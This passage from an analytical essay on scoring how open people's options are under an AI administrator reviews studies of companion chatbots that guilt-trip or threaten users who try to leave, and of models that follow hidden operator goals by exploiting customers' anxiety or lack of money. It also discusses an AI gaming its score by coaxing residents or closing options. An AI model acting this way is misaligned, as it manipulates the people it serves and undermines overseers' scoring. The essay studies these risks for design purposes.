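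Still, even the most effective reply kept people for only about a minute and a half on average, and nobody in the experiment had much reason to leave at any particular moment. This is weak evidence that a chatbot could keep a resident from taking a job outside the district by the same means. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) also gives some reason for doubt. It assigned people either to talk to a companion chatbot or to play word games, and asked them four weeks after the study ended whether they had carried on. Only 22 per cent of the chatbot group had, compared with 62 per cent of the word-game group. But these people had been told to use a chatbot, and someone who seeks out a companion may be more likely to keep using it.

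*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and it draws on chat excerpts from most of them. The companions coaxed users into further conversation and claimed to need their care. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The sample is far too small to show how common this behavior is, and some of the relationships were already over, so the study doesn't change the audit's percentages. But the attachments it covers lasted much longer than 15 minutes, which makes them closer to that of a resident who has talked to the same AI for years.

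### What general-purpose models do

Companion apps have a commercial reason to hold on to users. To test whether general-purpose language models behave similarly, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, wrote 660 prompts designed to bring out six kinds of dark pattern and tried them on 14 models. The patterns appeared in 48 per cent of conversations on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 30 to 61 per cent. The "user retention" category, where the rate was 77 per cent, measures whether the chatbot feigns friendship. None of its prompts requires a user who is trying to leave, so the figure doesn't show how models respond when someone does.

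The DarkBench figures are now mainly of historical interest because they describe models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, answering one adversarial prompt at a time. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025) added 401 examples with expert annotations, and tests from 2026 use newer models and longer conversations.

In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten models play companions to simulated users who pressed them towards harmful behaviour. The share of conversations that turned unsafe rose from 9.8 per cent when the companion replied once to 28.1 per cent when it replied seven times. Only 16 per cent of the unsafe seven-reply conversations turned unsafe at the first reply, so a single-reply test like DarkBench would miss most of them. Averaged over all conversation lengths, the rate was 3.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna and 43.2 per cent for the much older Qwen3-32B. These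 rates cover 13 kinds of harm, from hate speech to self-harm, and only some, such as control and manipulation, concern a person's choices.

The closest match to the district's AI is an assistant with a goal that the user doesn't share. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded which of two options each of 15 models recommended to a customer. They then told each model to get the customer to take the other option. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times when it had no instructions, but once it had the hidden goal, it cited her money troubles as a reason to take the voucher.

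Fourteen of the 15 models followed the hidden goal. The nine open models in the test, all fairly small, pushed the operator's option in 13.9 per cent of replies without a goal and 54.1 per cent with one. The three Gemini models pushed it in 86.5 to 91.4 per cent of replies with the goal. GPT-6.1-sol was the exception, pushing it in 2.1 per cent of replies or less under every instruction. Twelve models also used the customer's distress or lack of money to support the push. The open models did this 6.7 percentage points more often to a customer who said she was anxious than to one who said she was calm, after allowing for their behaviour without a goal. For lack of money, the difference was 10.4 points. But they exploited a customer who said she didn't understand the subject slightly less often than one who said she did.

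*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such percentages. In its tests of frontier models, rates of manipulation varied widely with the prompt and the scenario, and the most extreme rates appeared only when the prompt explicitly permitted manipulation, which is not typical of deployed systems. Jiang and colleagues used a milder basic instruction, a single sentence stating the objective, and a business could easily write one like it. The AI in the district would not need even that sentence, because it already loses 10 points when a resident leaves.

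None of these tests of models measured whether a real person gave in. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model used manipulative techniques when told to, and it changed what people believed and did, but how often it used the techniques did not reliably predict how much people changed. Counting guilt trips in transcripts is therefore a poor substitute, in an option score, for finding out what happens to people who try to leave. Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish manipulation, which bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, from coercion, which restricts their choices by force, and from nudging, which changes how the choices are arranged. These distinctions matter for assigning blame, but the score falls if fewer residents who want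 to leave manage to do so, whichever method the AI used.

### "She would succeed if she tried"

Even with a plain form and a silent AI, some residents who want to leave won't leave. They are a problem for Garnett's test (whether she would do it if she tried) and for Cote's (how likely she is to succeed if she intends to). Both tests resemble the conditional account of ability, which G. E. Moore made famous in 1912. In its simplest form, the account is that a person can do something if and only if she would do it if she chose to.

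Keith Lehrer's *Cans without Ifs* (1968) gives the standard counterexample. Lehrer imagines being offered a bowl of small red sweets when he has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. The conditional is true, since nothing is wrong with his arm and he would take a sweet if he chose to. But he can't choose to, so he can't take one.

Suppose that 100 residents want to leave. Ninety freeze when they see an official envelope and never open it. The other ten send the form, and each has a 98 per cent chance of getting through both steps. A score based only on what happens to people who try will put the availability of leaving at 98 per cent, which is accurate only for those ten.

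One way to save the conditional account is to add that the person must also be able to choose. But then "able to choose" needs an explanation, and if it means that she would choose if she chose to choose, the same problem remains. Another way is to replace choosing with trying, which deals with some phobias. If Lehrer's sufferer reaches for the bowl and his hand stops halfway, he has tried and failed, so he correctly counts as unable. This doesn't help with a person who can't even begin to try. An unconscious man presumably would raise his arm if he tried, so he would wrongly count as able to raise it.

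A more promising repair is to predict what she would do if she had the aim, as Heitzig and Potham's behaviour model does. An accurate model predicts that a resident with this fear would not open the envelope even if she wanted to leave, so the score falls, as it should. If the model assumes that anyone who wants to leave will send the form, Lehrer's problem returns.

The strength of the aim still matters. The same resident might open the envelope at once if her house were on fire. It would be odd to say that she was therefore able to open it all along, but also odd to call her as unable as someone who is unconscious. Between these extremes, her ability is a matter of degree, as it is in cases of weak will. It is sensible to assume an aim of ordinary strength, the kind that gets most people to fill in a form.

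It is also a mistake to treat a single failure as proof of inability. J. L. Austin pointed out in *Ifs and Cans* (1956) that a good golfer may miss a short putt that he could have holed. Similarly, one abandoned form shows very little about whether a resident could have completed it, so a score has to use success rates over many attempts or many similar people.

Low take-up doesn't show whether residents are frightened, contented or uninformed. A practical way to tell the frightened from the contented is to remove only the part that might frighten a resident, for example by letting a friend send the form for her. If she accepts with relief, she wanted to go. If she says she is happy where she is, she probably means it, unless the friend has been pressuring her.

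### Learned helplessness

An AI could also make people less able to try. In the 1960s, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave dogs electric shocks. Some dogs could stop the shocks by pressing a panel with their heads. Each of the others received the same shocks as a partner in the first group but could not stop them. Later, the researchers put each dog in a box where it could escape shocks by jumping over a low barrier. Dogs that had been able to stop the earlier shocks escaped normally, as did most dogs that had not been shocked before. Across the whole series of experiments, about two thirds of the dogs that had had no control did not escape, and many of these lay down and whined.

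Since the matched dogs had received identical shocks, pain alone could not explain the difference. Seligman and Maier concluded that the helpless dogs had stopped trying because they had learned that nothing they did mattered. Donald Hiroto (1974) found something similar in students, using loud noise instead of shocks. Students who at first could not turn off the noise were worse at turning it off later, when a simple hand movement would have done it.

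At any point in the second box, a dog would have escaped if it had jumped. Any score based on that conditional would have rated escape as fully available.

Half a century later, Maier and Seligman (2016) reversed part of the theory in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty*. Drawing mainly on research into the brains of rats, they concluded that passivity is the normal reaction to prolonged distress, and that animals learn that they have control rather than learning to be helpless. Detecting control activates part of the prefrontal cortex, which then suppresses the passive reaction. The behaviour observed in the original experiments still stands, but the revised theory holds that the dogs that escaped were the ones that had learned something.

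On the original theory, the AI would harm the district's residents by teaching them that effort is useless, for instance by rejecting forms at random. On the revised theory, prolonged distress is enough to cause the harm if residents have had no experience of controlling it. An AI that fills in every form for them may therefore leave them without that experience when they first face a serious obstacle alone. This extrapolates from shocks and noise to paperwork, and could easily be wrong about the size of the effect. But it suggests that a resident's record of getting ordinary things done, such as changing doctor or winning a small appeal, is worth protecting for its effect on the larger options.

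How much control people feel they have is separate from how many actions they have. Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz (2025), in *Testing an Integrative Framework for the Sense of Control*, asked 71 people which of two virtual rooms they would rather be in when a gold coin appeared at an unknown spot. A count of the available actions best explained the choices of 17 people, while a measure of how easily they could reach different places better explained the choices of 50 others. About two thirds of those 50 preferred having many places they might reach, and the rest preferred fewer places they could reach for certain. People who believed more strongly that they controlled their own lives tended to accept the uncertainty, though the researchers say this needs more data. If it holds up, an AI that made the result of an exit application less predictable would most discourage residents who already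 doubted their control over their lives. The experiment can't show whether anyone would have acted, because the participants knew that the experimenter would pick the best action for them.

### Coaxing

Counting fear as an obstacle can discourage an AI from begging a resident to stay, but it can also reward the AI for nagging her to leave. If the score falls because she is too frightened to go, the AI can raise it by making her bolder. It could remind her every morning that she once talked about moving, tell her that her neighbours managed it, and book an interview for her.

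Holding a resident's aims fixed removes part of the danger, since the score doesn't fall if she is content to stay at home. But the AI could still raise the score by making her less nervous. It would have a reason to train everyone in the district to face interviews, including people who don't want to go anywhere, and to treat a resident's objection to the training as another symptom of nervousness.

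One reply is that the score should count only obstacles that the AI created or could remove on request. If the AI's warnings about the outside world have frightened her, her fear counts. If she dreads the interview and asks to send a written statement instead, the interview counts until the AI agrees. If she has been afraid of travelling since childhood, that fear doesn't count, so the AI gains nothing by trying to cure it. This rule works well for the goodbye messages, because the chatbot wrote the manipulative reply. When the researchers replaced it with a neutral one, people left in about 16 seconds.

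It works less well when an obstacle has a long history. A resident's fear of officials may come from her father, from an unpleasant clerk 20 years ago and from last year's health review, and nobody can tell how much each contributed. Under the revised theory of helplessness, an AI can also contribute to her passivity merely by never giving her anything to control, which makes the causes even harder to separate. If the score leaves out her childhood fear, it will count leaving as an open option when she can't take it. As with costs, it is better to record every fear that stops her and let the operators decide separately which changes earn or lose the AI points.

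The words "on request" are more of a problem, because they raise the same difficulty as Lehrer's example of the sweets. A resident who can't open an official envelope probably can't write to ask the authorities for a different one. She would get help if she asked, but that is no use to her if she can't ask. So some offers have to come without a request. Someone other than the AI could make them on fixed dates, in the same words for everyone, and with "no" as easy to answer as "yes", to keep them from becoming pressure. She could also name a friend in advance who may ask for help on her behalf.

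It is also unclear whether an adviser should always stop at the first refusal. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) reports 2,550 conversations in which a simulated user mentioned suicidal thoughts and then kept refusing the chatbot's suggestion to seek outside help. The study measured how many refusals each of 17 chatbots received before it stopped recommending help. Some stopped almost immediately and others persisted much longer, with companies' most advanced models at both ends of the range. Many people would want a chatbot to ask more than once when a life is at stake, but few would want the same persistence about moving house. How often to ask again depends on how much harm a mistaken refusal would do, and the AI shouldn't be the one to decide that if it gains from the answer.

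The most defensible rule treats gains and losses differently. The AI should lose points for any pressure or fear it adds, whether or not the resident complains. It should gain points only for changing the procedure or for giving help that she or her chosen friend has accepted, and never for changing her. Someone with a lifelong fear of travelling would get little from this rule except an open offer, and her doctor may be able to do more. But the rule would give the AI a reason to let the resident send a written statement instead of attending the interview, but not to telephone and ask why she hadn't sent it.

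## How firms meet legal duties to offer choice, and how courts test them

Regulated firms are the closest existing parallel to the AI in the district. A law requires a firm to leave its customers an option, the firm earns more if they don't use it, and its staff can try many versions of a screen and keep whichever loses the least money. How firms have handled such laws is therefore some evidence of how an optimizer would respond to an option score. Courts have also had to work out when a nominal option is an effective one.

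Firms and AIs differ in ways that mostly suggest an AI would be harder to restrain. A firm has lawyers who warn it about fines, and it has a reputation to lose. Its rivals have a reason to complain and sometimes the money to sue, whereas nobody profits when a resident leaves the district. Its managers also know what a rule is for, so a court can use their emails to show that they evaded it on purpose. An AI could arrive at the same screen by trial and error, without knowing the rule's purpose or leaving any emails as evidence. An AI built on a language model would probably understand the purpose, but its score might not depend on it. However, designers can inspect and retrain an AI much more freely than a regulator can reorganise a company.

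### Apple's payment links

Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple in 2020 over the App Store, where Apple typically takes 15 to 30 per cent of what people spend inside apps. Epic lost nine of its ten claims. On the tenth, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ordered Apple in 2021 to stop prohibiting developers from including buttons or links that send customers to other ways of paying. Apple's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) points out that the order was 75 words long and repeated the offending guideline almost word for word.

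Apple dropped the prohibition in January 2024 but kept most of its commission, charging 12 to 27 per cent on purchases through outside links instead of the usual 15 to 30 (MacRumors, *Supreme Court Will Hear Apple's Appeal in Epic Games App Store Fight*, 2026). The charge covered purchases made within seven days of following a link (Thubron, *Apple's fight with Epic over App Store fees reaches the Supreme Court*, 2026). Apple also restricted where links could appear and how they could look, and showed a full-screen warning to people who pressed one.

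A developer who sells something for $10 through Apple's own system keeps $7.00. If the sale goes through a link instead, Apple takes $2.70 and a card processor takes perhaps 35 cents, which leaves $6.95. If the warning also deters one customer in five, the developer averages $5.56 for each customer who set out to buy, so few developers who did this sum would use a link.

Gonzalez Rogers found that by May 2024 only 34 of about 136,000 developers had applied to use links, and 17 of them had not been selling anything inside their apps. She also quoted an employee who had worked on the warning and wanted the phrase "external website" because it "sounds scary". In April 2025 she held Apple in contempt of court, barred it from charging any fee on linked purchases, and referred the matter to federal prosecutors. Within about a week, Amazon added a button to its Kindle app that took readers to its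 website to buy books. This suggests that developers had wanted links but Apple's terms had deterred them.

In December 2025 an appeal court upheld the contempt finding but reversed part of the lower court's order. Judge Milan Smith (2025), writing for a three-judge panel in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc*, accepted that the 2021 order did not mention commissions but held that a party can be in contempt for violating an order's "spirit". The panel thought the total ban on fees went too far. Bloomberg Government's *Apple Loses Appeals Court Ruling in App Store Fight With Epic* quotes it as holding that Apple "is entitled to some compensation" for the use of its intellectual property. Gonzalez Rogers must now set a reasonable fee, but a fee high enough to deter developers from using links would bring back the original problem.

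The panel also changed her order so that Apple had to let developers make their links as prominent as its own payment button, but could stop them from making the links more prominent. It overturned, for lack of evidence, her ruling that Apple had to let developers in its reduced-commission programmes use links. The law firm Perkins Coie calls excluding these developers a Hobson's choice, because they would have to give up the programmes' benefits to use links. The AI in the district gives a resident the same kind of choice if it takes away her housing allowance when she moves out.

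The US Supreme Court agreed on 30 June 2026 to hear Apple's appeal, and argument is scheduled for 11 January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *Justices To Hear Apple App Store Contempt Case In January*). The justices will consider only whether a company can be in contempt for breaching the spirit of an order, not what Apple may charge (The News International, *Apple vs Epic*). Apple argues that a court must first have clearly forbidden the exact conduct. Epic replies in a brief that this would lead to "a never-ending game of whack-a-mole" (quoted in Atkins, 2026, *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'*). The Justice Department has largely taken Apple's side, saying that the courts penalized Apple improperly (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Wants Time In Apple's High Court Contempt Args*), but it accepts that some of the restrictions on links deserved contempt, including a rule that buttons must be plain, with no contrasting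 background.

Apple's argument rests on the principle that people should be able to find out what a court has forbidden before it punishes them. That is a serious concern for courts, but it has much less force for an AI, because the district's designers can mark the AI down for a trick they had not foreseen without treating anyone unfairly. They would have to discover the trick first, though, and proving Apple's took more than a year and access to its internal documents.

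### Cancelling Amazon Prime

The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a 2010 US law, requires companies that bill online customers repeatedly to give them "simple mechanisms" for stopping the charges. In June 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, sued Amazon over its Prime membership. According to the FTC's complaint, customers could join with one or two clicks but needed at least six to cancel, across four pages with fifteen options. Amazon's staff had named the cancellation process Iliad, after Homer's poem about a long war. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reports that the FTC believed the process was meant to suppress cancellations.

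There is limited evidence on how well Iliad worked. Business Insider reported in 2022, from internal documents, that cancellations had dropped by 14 per cent at one point in 2017 after Amazon introduced it. This was a comparison over time rather than an experiment, so something else may explain part of the drop. A drop of that size is plausible, though, because if each of six clicks lost 2.5 per cent of the people who reached it, about 14 per cent would not finish cancelling.

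No court ruled on whether Amazon's six-click cancellation process was simple. The FTC's *Stipulated Final Order* records that a judge found on 17 September 2025 that Amazon broke the law by taking customers' billing details before disclosing all the terms. A jury trial on the remaining issues began on 22 September, and the parties settled on its fourth day, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion and, as Willkie (2025) notes, neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

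TV Tech's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Case* divides the settlement into a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers. The refunds average about $43 per customer, or roughly three months of membership at $14.99 a month. With the penalty, the total is about $71 per customer. Nobody outside Amazon knows how much the Iliad design earned, so it is hard to tell whether a firm that expected to pay this much would have built it anyway. It is similarly hard to set the weight of the penalty in an option score without knowing how much an AI gains by making options harder to use.

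Under the settlement, Amazon must show a clear button for declining Prime and remove one that read "No, I don't want Free Shipping". It must let people cancel by the same method they used to join, without making the process difficult, costly or time-consuming. Two executives must comply with the order for three years. According to PBS's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations it duped customers*, some customers would get refunds of up to $51 automatically, while more than 30 million others, including people affected by the cancellation process, could file claims. Having to apply lowers take-up, so the second group will presumably collect a smaller share of what it is owed.

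The FTC also wrote a general rule that cancelling must be at least as easy as signing up, but an appeal court struck it down in July 2025 on procedural grounds. "At least as easy" is simpler to measure than "simple", since an inspector can count the clicks and minutes each process takes. The standard is less useful in the district, because residents born there never signed up, so their exit has no sign-up process to be compared with. For newcomers, an AI could meet the standard by making it harder to move in.

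### Refusing cookies

Under EU law, a website needs a visitor's consent before it can store or read most tracking cookies (small files that let companies recognise a browser). Consent must be freely given and as easy to withdraw as to give. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that a box ticked in advance does not count as consent.

Midas Nouwens, Ilaria Liccardi and colleagues studied compliance in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020) by collecting the consent pop-ups of 680 popular UK websites that used one of the five most common consent tools. Only 11.8 per cent met three minimum conditions: consent was explicit, refusing was as easy as accepting, and no boxes were pre-ticked. Half had no button for refusing everything.

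They then ran an experiment with 40 people, using a browser extension that showed them eight pop-up designs. Moving the refusal button off the first page increased consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Putting more detailed choices on the first page reduced it by 8 to 20 points. It made no difference whether the pop-up blocked the page or sat at the edge. Visitors could refuse in every version if they kept clicking, so counting the options would have given all eight designs the same score.

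Forty people is a small sample, but later work supports the main result. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, also randomized pop-ups through a browser extension. They found that hiding an option behind one more click changed people's choices considerably, while purely visual tricks had less effect. People accepted all cookies more than half the time even when the design was neutral, so a high consent rate doesn't prove manipulation. Bielova and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions*, disagree somewhat about visual design. In their experiment with 3,947 people in France, highlighting the decline button had a substantial effect. The designs also influenced what people chose on neutral pop-ups shortly afterwards, so testing one screen at a time may miss part of the harm.

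In January 2022 France's data protection authority announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook, because visitors could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse. Regulators can easily check whether a site has a single button for refusing everything, but firms can easily get around that requirement by charging for refusal. From November 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook, let Europeans choose between accepting personalised advertising and paying a monthly fee of about €10. Either choice took only a few clicks. The European Commission fined Meta €200 million over this in April 2025, and announced that December that Meta would offer users a way to share less data and see less personalised advertising. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed a law that would let people refuse cookies with one click and stop websites from asking again for six months.

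### Choosing a search engine

In the three cases so far, firms made an option unpleasant to use. With search engines, regulators got the option displayed prominently, but most people still didn't choose it.

The European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018, partly for making phone manufacturers install its search app. Google's remedy was a choice screen, a page that asks the owner of a new Android phone to pick a search engine. From March 2020 it listed Google and three rivals that Google selected by auction. An auction favours the rivals that earn the most from each user, which may not be the ones people most want to see. In September 2021 Google dropped the auction and lengthened the list. Since March 2024, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law for the largest platforms, has required such screens.

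Decarolis, Li and Paternollo estimate in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* that the original European remedy reduced Google's share of mobile searches by less than one percentage point. A similar remedy in Russia reduced it by more than ten points. Russia had a strong local rival, Yandex, so a choice screen can have a large effect when it lists an alternative that people already know and like. The small effect in Europe could mean either that people prefer Google or that something other than effort keeps them from switching.

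*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), by Hunt Allcott, Juan Camilo Castillo and colleagues, reports a field experiment with Americans who searched the web on desktop computers. The researchers designed it to separate three obstacles to switching search engines: the effort involved, mistaken beliefs about quality, and inattention. They tested each with a different intervention.

- Switching cost: they made some Google users choose a search engine on the spot, which took away most of the effort of switching. The share using Bing, Microsoft's search engine, rose by only 1.1 percentage points.
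- Beliefs: they paid others to use Bing for two weeks. On average, those who accepted came to think better of it, and 33 per cent preferred to carry on with it.
- Inattention: they changed the default from Google to Bing for a further group. Many of these people never changed it back, although they could have done so at any time.

In the researchers' model, correcting people's beliefs and removing the obstacles to choice would together raise Bing's share by 15 percentage points. On their evidence, a choice screen addresses the smallest of the three problems. The district's equivalent would be a page shown to every resident each January, with equally large buttons for staying and leaving. It would remove almost all the friction and ensure that everyone had thought of leaving. But a resident who has never lived anywhere else might still stay because she underestimates the alternatives, and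 she would learn more about them from a month's trial outside than from any screen.

The result may not carry over to larger decisions. The 33 per cent is a share of the people who agreed to try Bing for money, and those who refused may have had better reasons to dislike it. Using Bing for two weeks may also have created a habit, not just corrected a belief. The stakes were low too. In the model, fixing everything is worth about $6 per person per year, so it is sensible to give the choice little thought, whereas people probably think harder about decisions such as where to live.

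American courts have been less willing to require choice screens. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta, who had ruled in 2024 that Google illegally maintained its monopoly in search, declined to make the company show them.

### How the law tests a right

Each of these cases depended on a particular statute or order. Human rights law and EU law also have more general tests for a right that people hold but can't use.

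The best-known example comes from *Airey v. Ireland*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 1979. Johanna Airey wanted a legal separation from her husband. Only the High Court could grant one, and Ireland offered no legal aid for such cases. Even in the cheapest case, a lawyer would have cost £500 to £700, or 12 to 18 weeks of her take-home pay of £39.99 a week. The government argued that she was free to appear without a lawyer and that the state had put nothing in her way.

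The court rejected both arguments. It held that the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees rights that are "practical and effective", not "theoretical or illusory". The judges pointed to the complexity of the procedure and to how hard it is to argue one's own marriage case with detachment. They also noted that the applicant had a lawyer in all 255 separation cases brought in Ireland between 1972 and 1978. They held that a practical obstacle could breach the Convention just as a legal one could, and that a state sometimes has to act to remove it. Ireland could choose between providing legal aid and simplifying the procedure.

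Two parts of this reasoning would convert easily into conditions on an AI because they can be expressed as numbers. One is the cost of an option as a share of a person's income, and the other is the proportion of successful users who had help the person can't afford. But 255 out of 255 shows only that nobody went to court without a lawyer, not that anyone who tried would have lost. The judges had to combine the figure with what they knew of the procedure. An automated score based on the figure alone would sometimes count an option as ineffective when people could manage the procedure on their own.

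When someone claims a right under EU law in a national court, the national procedural rules must not make that right impossible in practice or excessively difficult to exercise. In *San Giorgio* (1983), a company sought repayment of charges that Italy had levied unlawfully. Italian law presumed that a company had passed such charges on to its customers unless it could prove otherwise with documents. The Court of Justice held that rules of evidence which make repayment virtually impossible or excessively difficult are incompatible with EU law. In a 2021 case about loans from a BNP Paribas subsidiary, the Court objected to a five-year time limit that began when the borrower accepted the loan, because it could expire before she knew she had a claim.

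The Court of Justice added in *Peterbroeck* (1995) that judges must look at a rule's place in the procedure as a whole. An official could defend each of the 200 steps separately, but under *Peterbroeck* the relevant fact is that a resident has a 13 per cent chance of getting through all of them. A score can measure that chance, but no numerical threshold defines "excessively". A court would decide by considering what the steps are for, and might accept a 13 per cent chance for a permit to keep explosives but not for moving house.

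Article 13 of the DMA, on anti-circumvention, comes much closer to listing the tricks in this section. It forbids a large platform from undermining its duties by any behaviour, whether contractual, commercial or technical, and specifically includes interface design. The platform also may not give worse service to people who use their rights under the Act, or make those rights "unduly difficult" to exercise, for instance by presenting choices in a way that isn't neutral.

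If the 2021 order against Apple had contained a clause like this, Apple could hardly have argued that the order covered only outright prohibitions. The dispute continues in Europe despite the broader wording there. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting how developers tell customers about offers outside the App Store, and Apple challenged the decision in court.

Inspectors can measure compliance with parts of Article 13. They can compare the service people receive before and after they use a right, or compare how many people accept on the firm's screen with how many accept when the order and colours are random. The Commission and the courts must decide how large a difference makes a choice "unduly difficult", and whether a firm has broken the catch-all ban on undermining a duty. That ban is useful because it can cover tricks nobody foresaw. An AI can't use a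 formula to determine whether it has broken such a ban, so somebody has to review what it does and be able to lower its score afterwards.

In 2000, the United Nations committee that oversees economic and social rights issued General Comment 14, on the right to health. The comment isn't legally binding, but it splits accessibility into four parts that are easier to measure. Health services must be open to everyone without discrimination. They must be within safe physical reach, including for people with disabilities. They must be affordable, and poorer households should not bear a disproportionate share of the expense. People must also be able to seek and receive information about health.

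An option score could include as conditions travel time, cost as a share of household income, and the proportion of people who can find a service when they need it. The committee doesn't say how many minutes or what share of income is too much, so people would have to use judgement to set the thresholds, but they can do so in advance and publish them. The list doesn't cover a resident who lives next to a free clinic and knows all about it but can't bring herself to open an official envelope.

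An option must meet every condition on the list. A clinic that charges a year's wages is inaccessible even if it is next door, and so is a free clinic that nobody has heard of. An AI that had to meet each condition separately couldn't make up for a high fee by running more buses to the clinic.

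## Scores that grade how open an option is

A condition such as "no more than a tenth of household income" sets a threshold, and an optimizer has no incentive to do better than it requires. A designer can instead use graded availability, which treats an option as open to a degree between 0 and 1. A fee, a queue, a missing web page and a frightening letter can then all lower the same number, so an AI gains nothing by switching from one obstacle to another. Researchers have proposed several such scores, but they disagree about what the number should measure and how to use the numbers once every option has one.

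### The chance of succeeding

Cote objects that nearly all earlier measures of freedom treat an option as either in a person's set or not, so two people with the same options must be equally free. In his counterexample, Weak-willed Willy and Resolute Regina can each complete job applications, solve logic problems, work on an essay or go out drinking with friends every night for a week. Both would love to go out, but they have deadlines and have resolved to work. Regina nearly always keeps her resolutions, and Willy hardly ever does. Counting options gives each of them four, but Cote thinks Willy is less free because he is less able to carry out three of them.

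Cote grades each option by the chance that the person succeeds in choosing it if she intends to, and measures freedom by the sum of the grades. If all four of Regina's options have a grade of 1, her total is 4. If Willy's grade is 1 for drinking and, say, 0.3 for each of the three kinds of work, his total is 1.9. Although Cote devised the measure for weakness of will, the grade can also reflect poverty, isolation, coercion or a lack of skill. In the district, the grade for leaving falls from 0.98 in January to 0.13 in December, so if the other four options stay at 1, the resident's total falls from 4.98 to 4.13.

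Uzunov (2020), in *Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom*, points out that the formula needs a correction before it can distinguish Willy from Regina. Côté attaches the grades to the set of options, and Willy and Regina face the same set, so they would have the same grades and tie again. Each person therefore needs her own grades. Uzunov also thinks that the emphasis on willpower undersells the idea, since the grades can reflect that a poor person must work longer and harder than a rich one for access to the same options.

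One might reply to Cote that Willy's options are worse than Regina's, not less open. Regina can "work on an essay", while Willy can only "struggle to work on an essay", much as Pettit's burdened option is a different and inferior one. Cote answers that some people value the struggle, and that even if Willy is one of them, he is more likely to fail. One might also reply that Willy is free only to try. But nobody is certain to succeed at anything, and anyone can try to fly to a moon of Jupiter by flapping their arms. Cote says that if freedom were only the freedom to try, we would all be equally free.

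Effort doesn't lower the grade if it is certain to succeed. A resident who would certainly finish 200 steps has a grade of 1 for leaving, however miserable the steps make her. Cote accepts this, saying that the steps reduce her welfare but not her freedom. He qualifies the result by treating options as whole courses of action, so a combination of actions gets a grade of 0 if the steps leave her no time for it.

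The total can also rise when an option disappears. If Willy's friends go out of town and the grade for each of his three work options rises from 0.3 to 0.9, he loses one of his four options but his total goes up from 1.9 to 2.7. This seems right for Willy, who wanted to work. It is less reassuring when an AI is scored this way, because the AI might close the road on the grounds that thoughts of leaving distract people from their appeals.

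Cote also applies the measure to nudges. Under the Save More Tomorrow programme, employers asked staff to commit part of a pay rise to their pensions before the rise arrived, when the money was less tempting. At the first company to take part, savings rates rose from 3.5 to 11.6 per cent. Cote counts this as a gain in freedom, because saving became easier to carry through and spending became no harder. He concedes a "potentially more chilling" implication, that subliminal messages could also increase freedom if they strengthened people's resolve.

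The grade measures how open an option is to someone who intends to take it, so it misses residents who have never heard that they may leave and those who cannot bring themselves to try.

### The influence a person has now

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, start from what people do. They train an assistant to maximise effective empowerment, the quantity that Yang and colleagues later showed could cost bystanders influence. It is

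E = expected value of Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

Here sₜ is the state at time t, aₜ is the person's action, and s⁺ is a later state, drawn at random with sooner states more likely than distant ones. I is the mutual information between the action and the later state. The person's actions come from the policy she actually follows, with no search for a better one. Because the sum runs over time, the assistant can also raise its score by leading her to situations where her actions will matter more.

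This score does fall when an option is unreliable. Suppose a resident has a 0.3 chance of filing an exit form this year. If every form works, her action gives 0.88 bits of information about where she will be. If the office loses half the forms, her action gives only 0.31 bits. But like Franzmeyer and colleagues' entropic choice, the score can't distinguish a resident who gave up from one who is content.

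Myers and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, effective empowerment sets a lower limit on how well people do on average across their possible goals. The assumptions are that these goals are spread evenly over all states of the world, that every state can eventually be reached, that people choose better actions more often than worse ones, and that the score covers a long enough period into the future. The method also requires the assistant to observe the person's actions and the same states she does. A real administration would meet few of these conditions exactly.

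Myers and colleagues tested the assistant in Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players share a kitchen, with a simulated partner trained by imitation. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 on average, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random and 39 when it tried to infer the partner's goals. With an older empowerment method, which measured how much the outcome varied when actions were random, the pair scored 5. Myers and colleagues attribute this low score to the difficulty of using the method in complex settings, so the result is only weak evidence for basing the measure on people's actual behaviour rather than random behaviour. None of the experiments involved real people.

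They also mention the risk, common to most scores in this field, that protecting a person's options can interfere with the one she has chosen. For example, a couple who have a child can travel to far fewer places on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children.

### No goal worse off

A rule called non-obstruction, which comes from the same line of work as attainable utility, considers goals one at a time. Let S be a set of goals that people might have, each of which gives a number to every possible outcome. For a goal P, let pol(P) be the policy people would follow if P were their goal, and let V be the result they could expect from it. The AI is non-obstructive with respect to S if

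V(P, with the AI on) ≥ V(P, with the AI off) for every P in S

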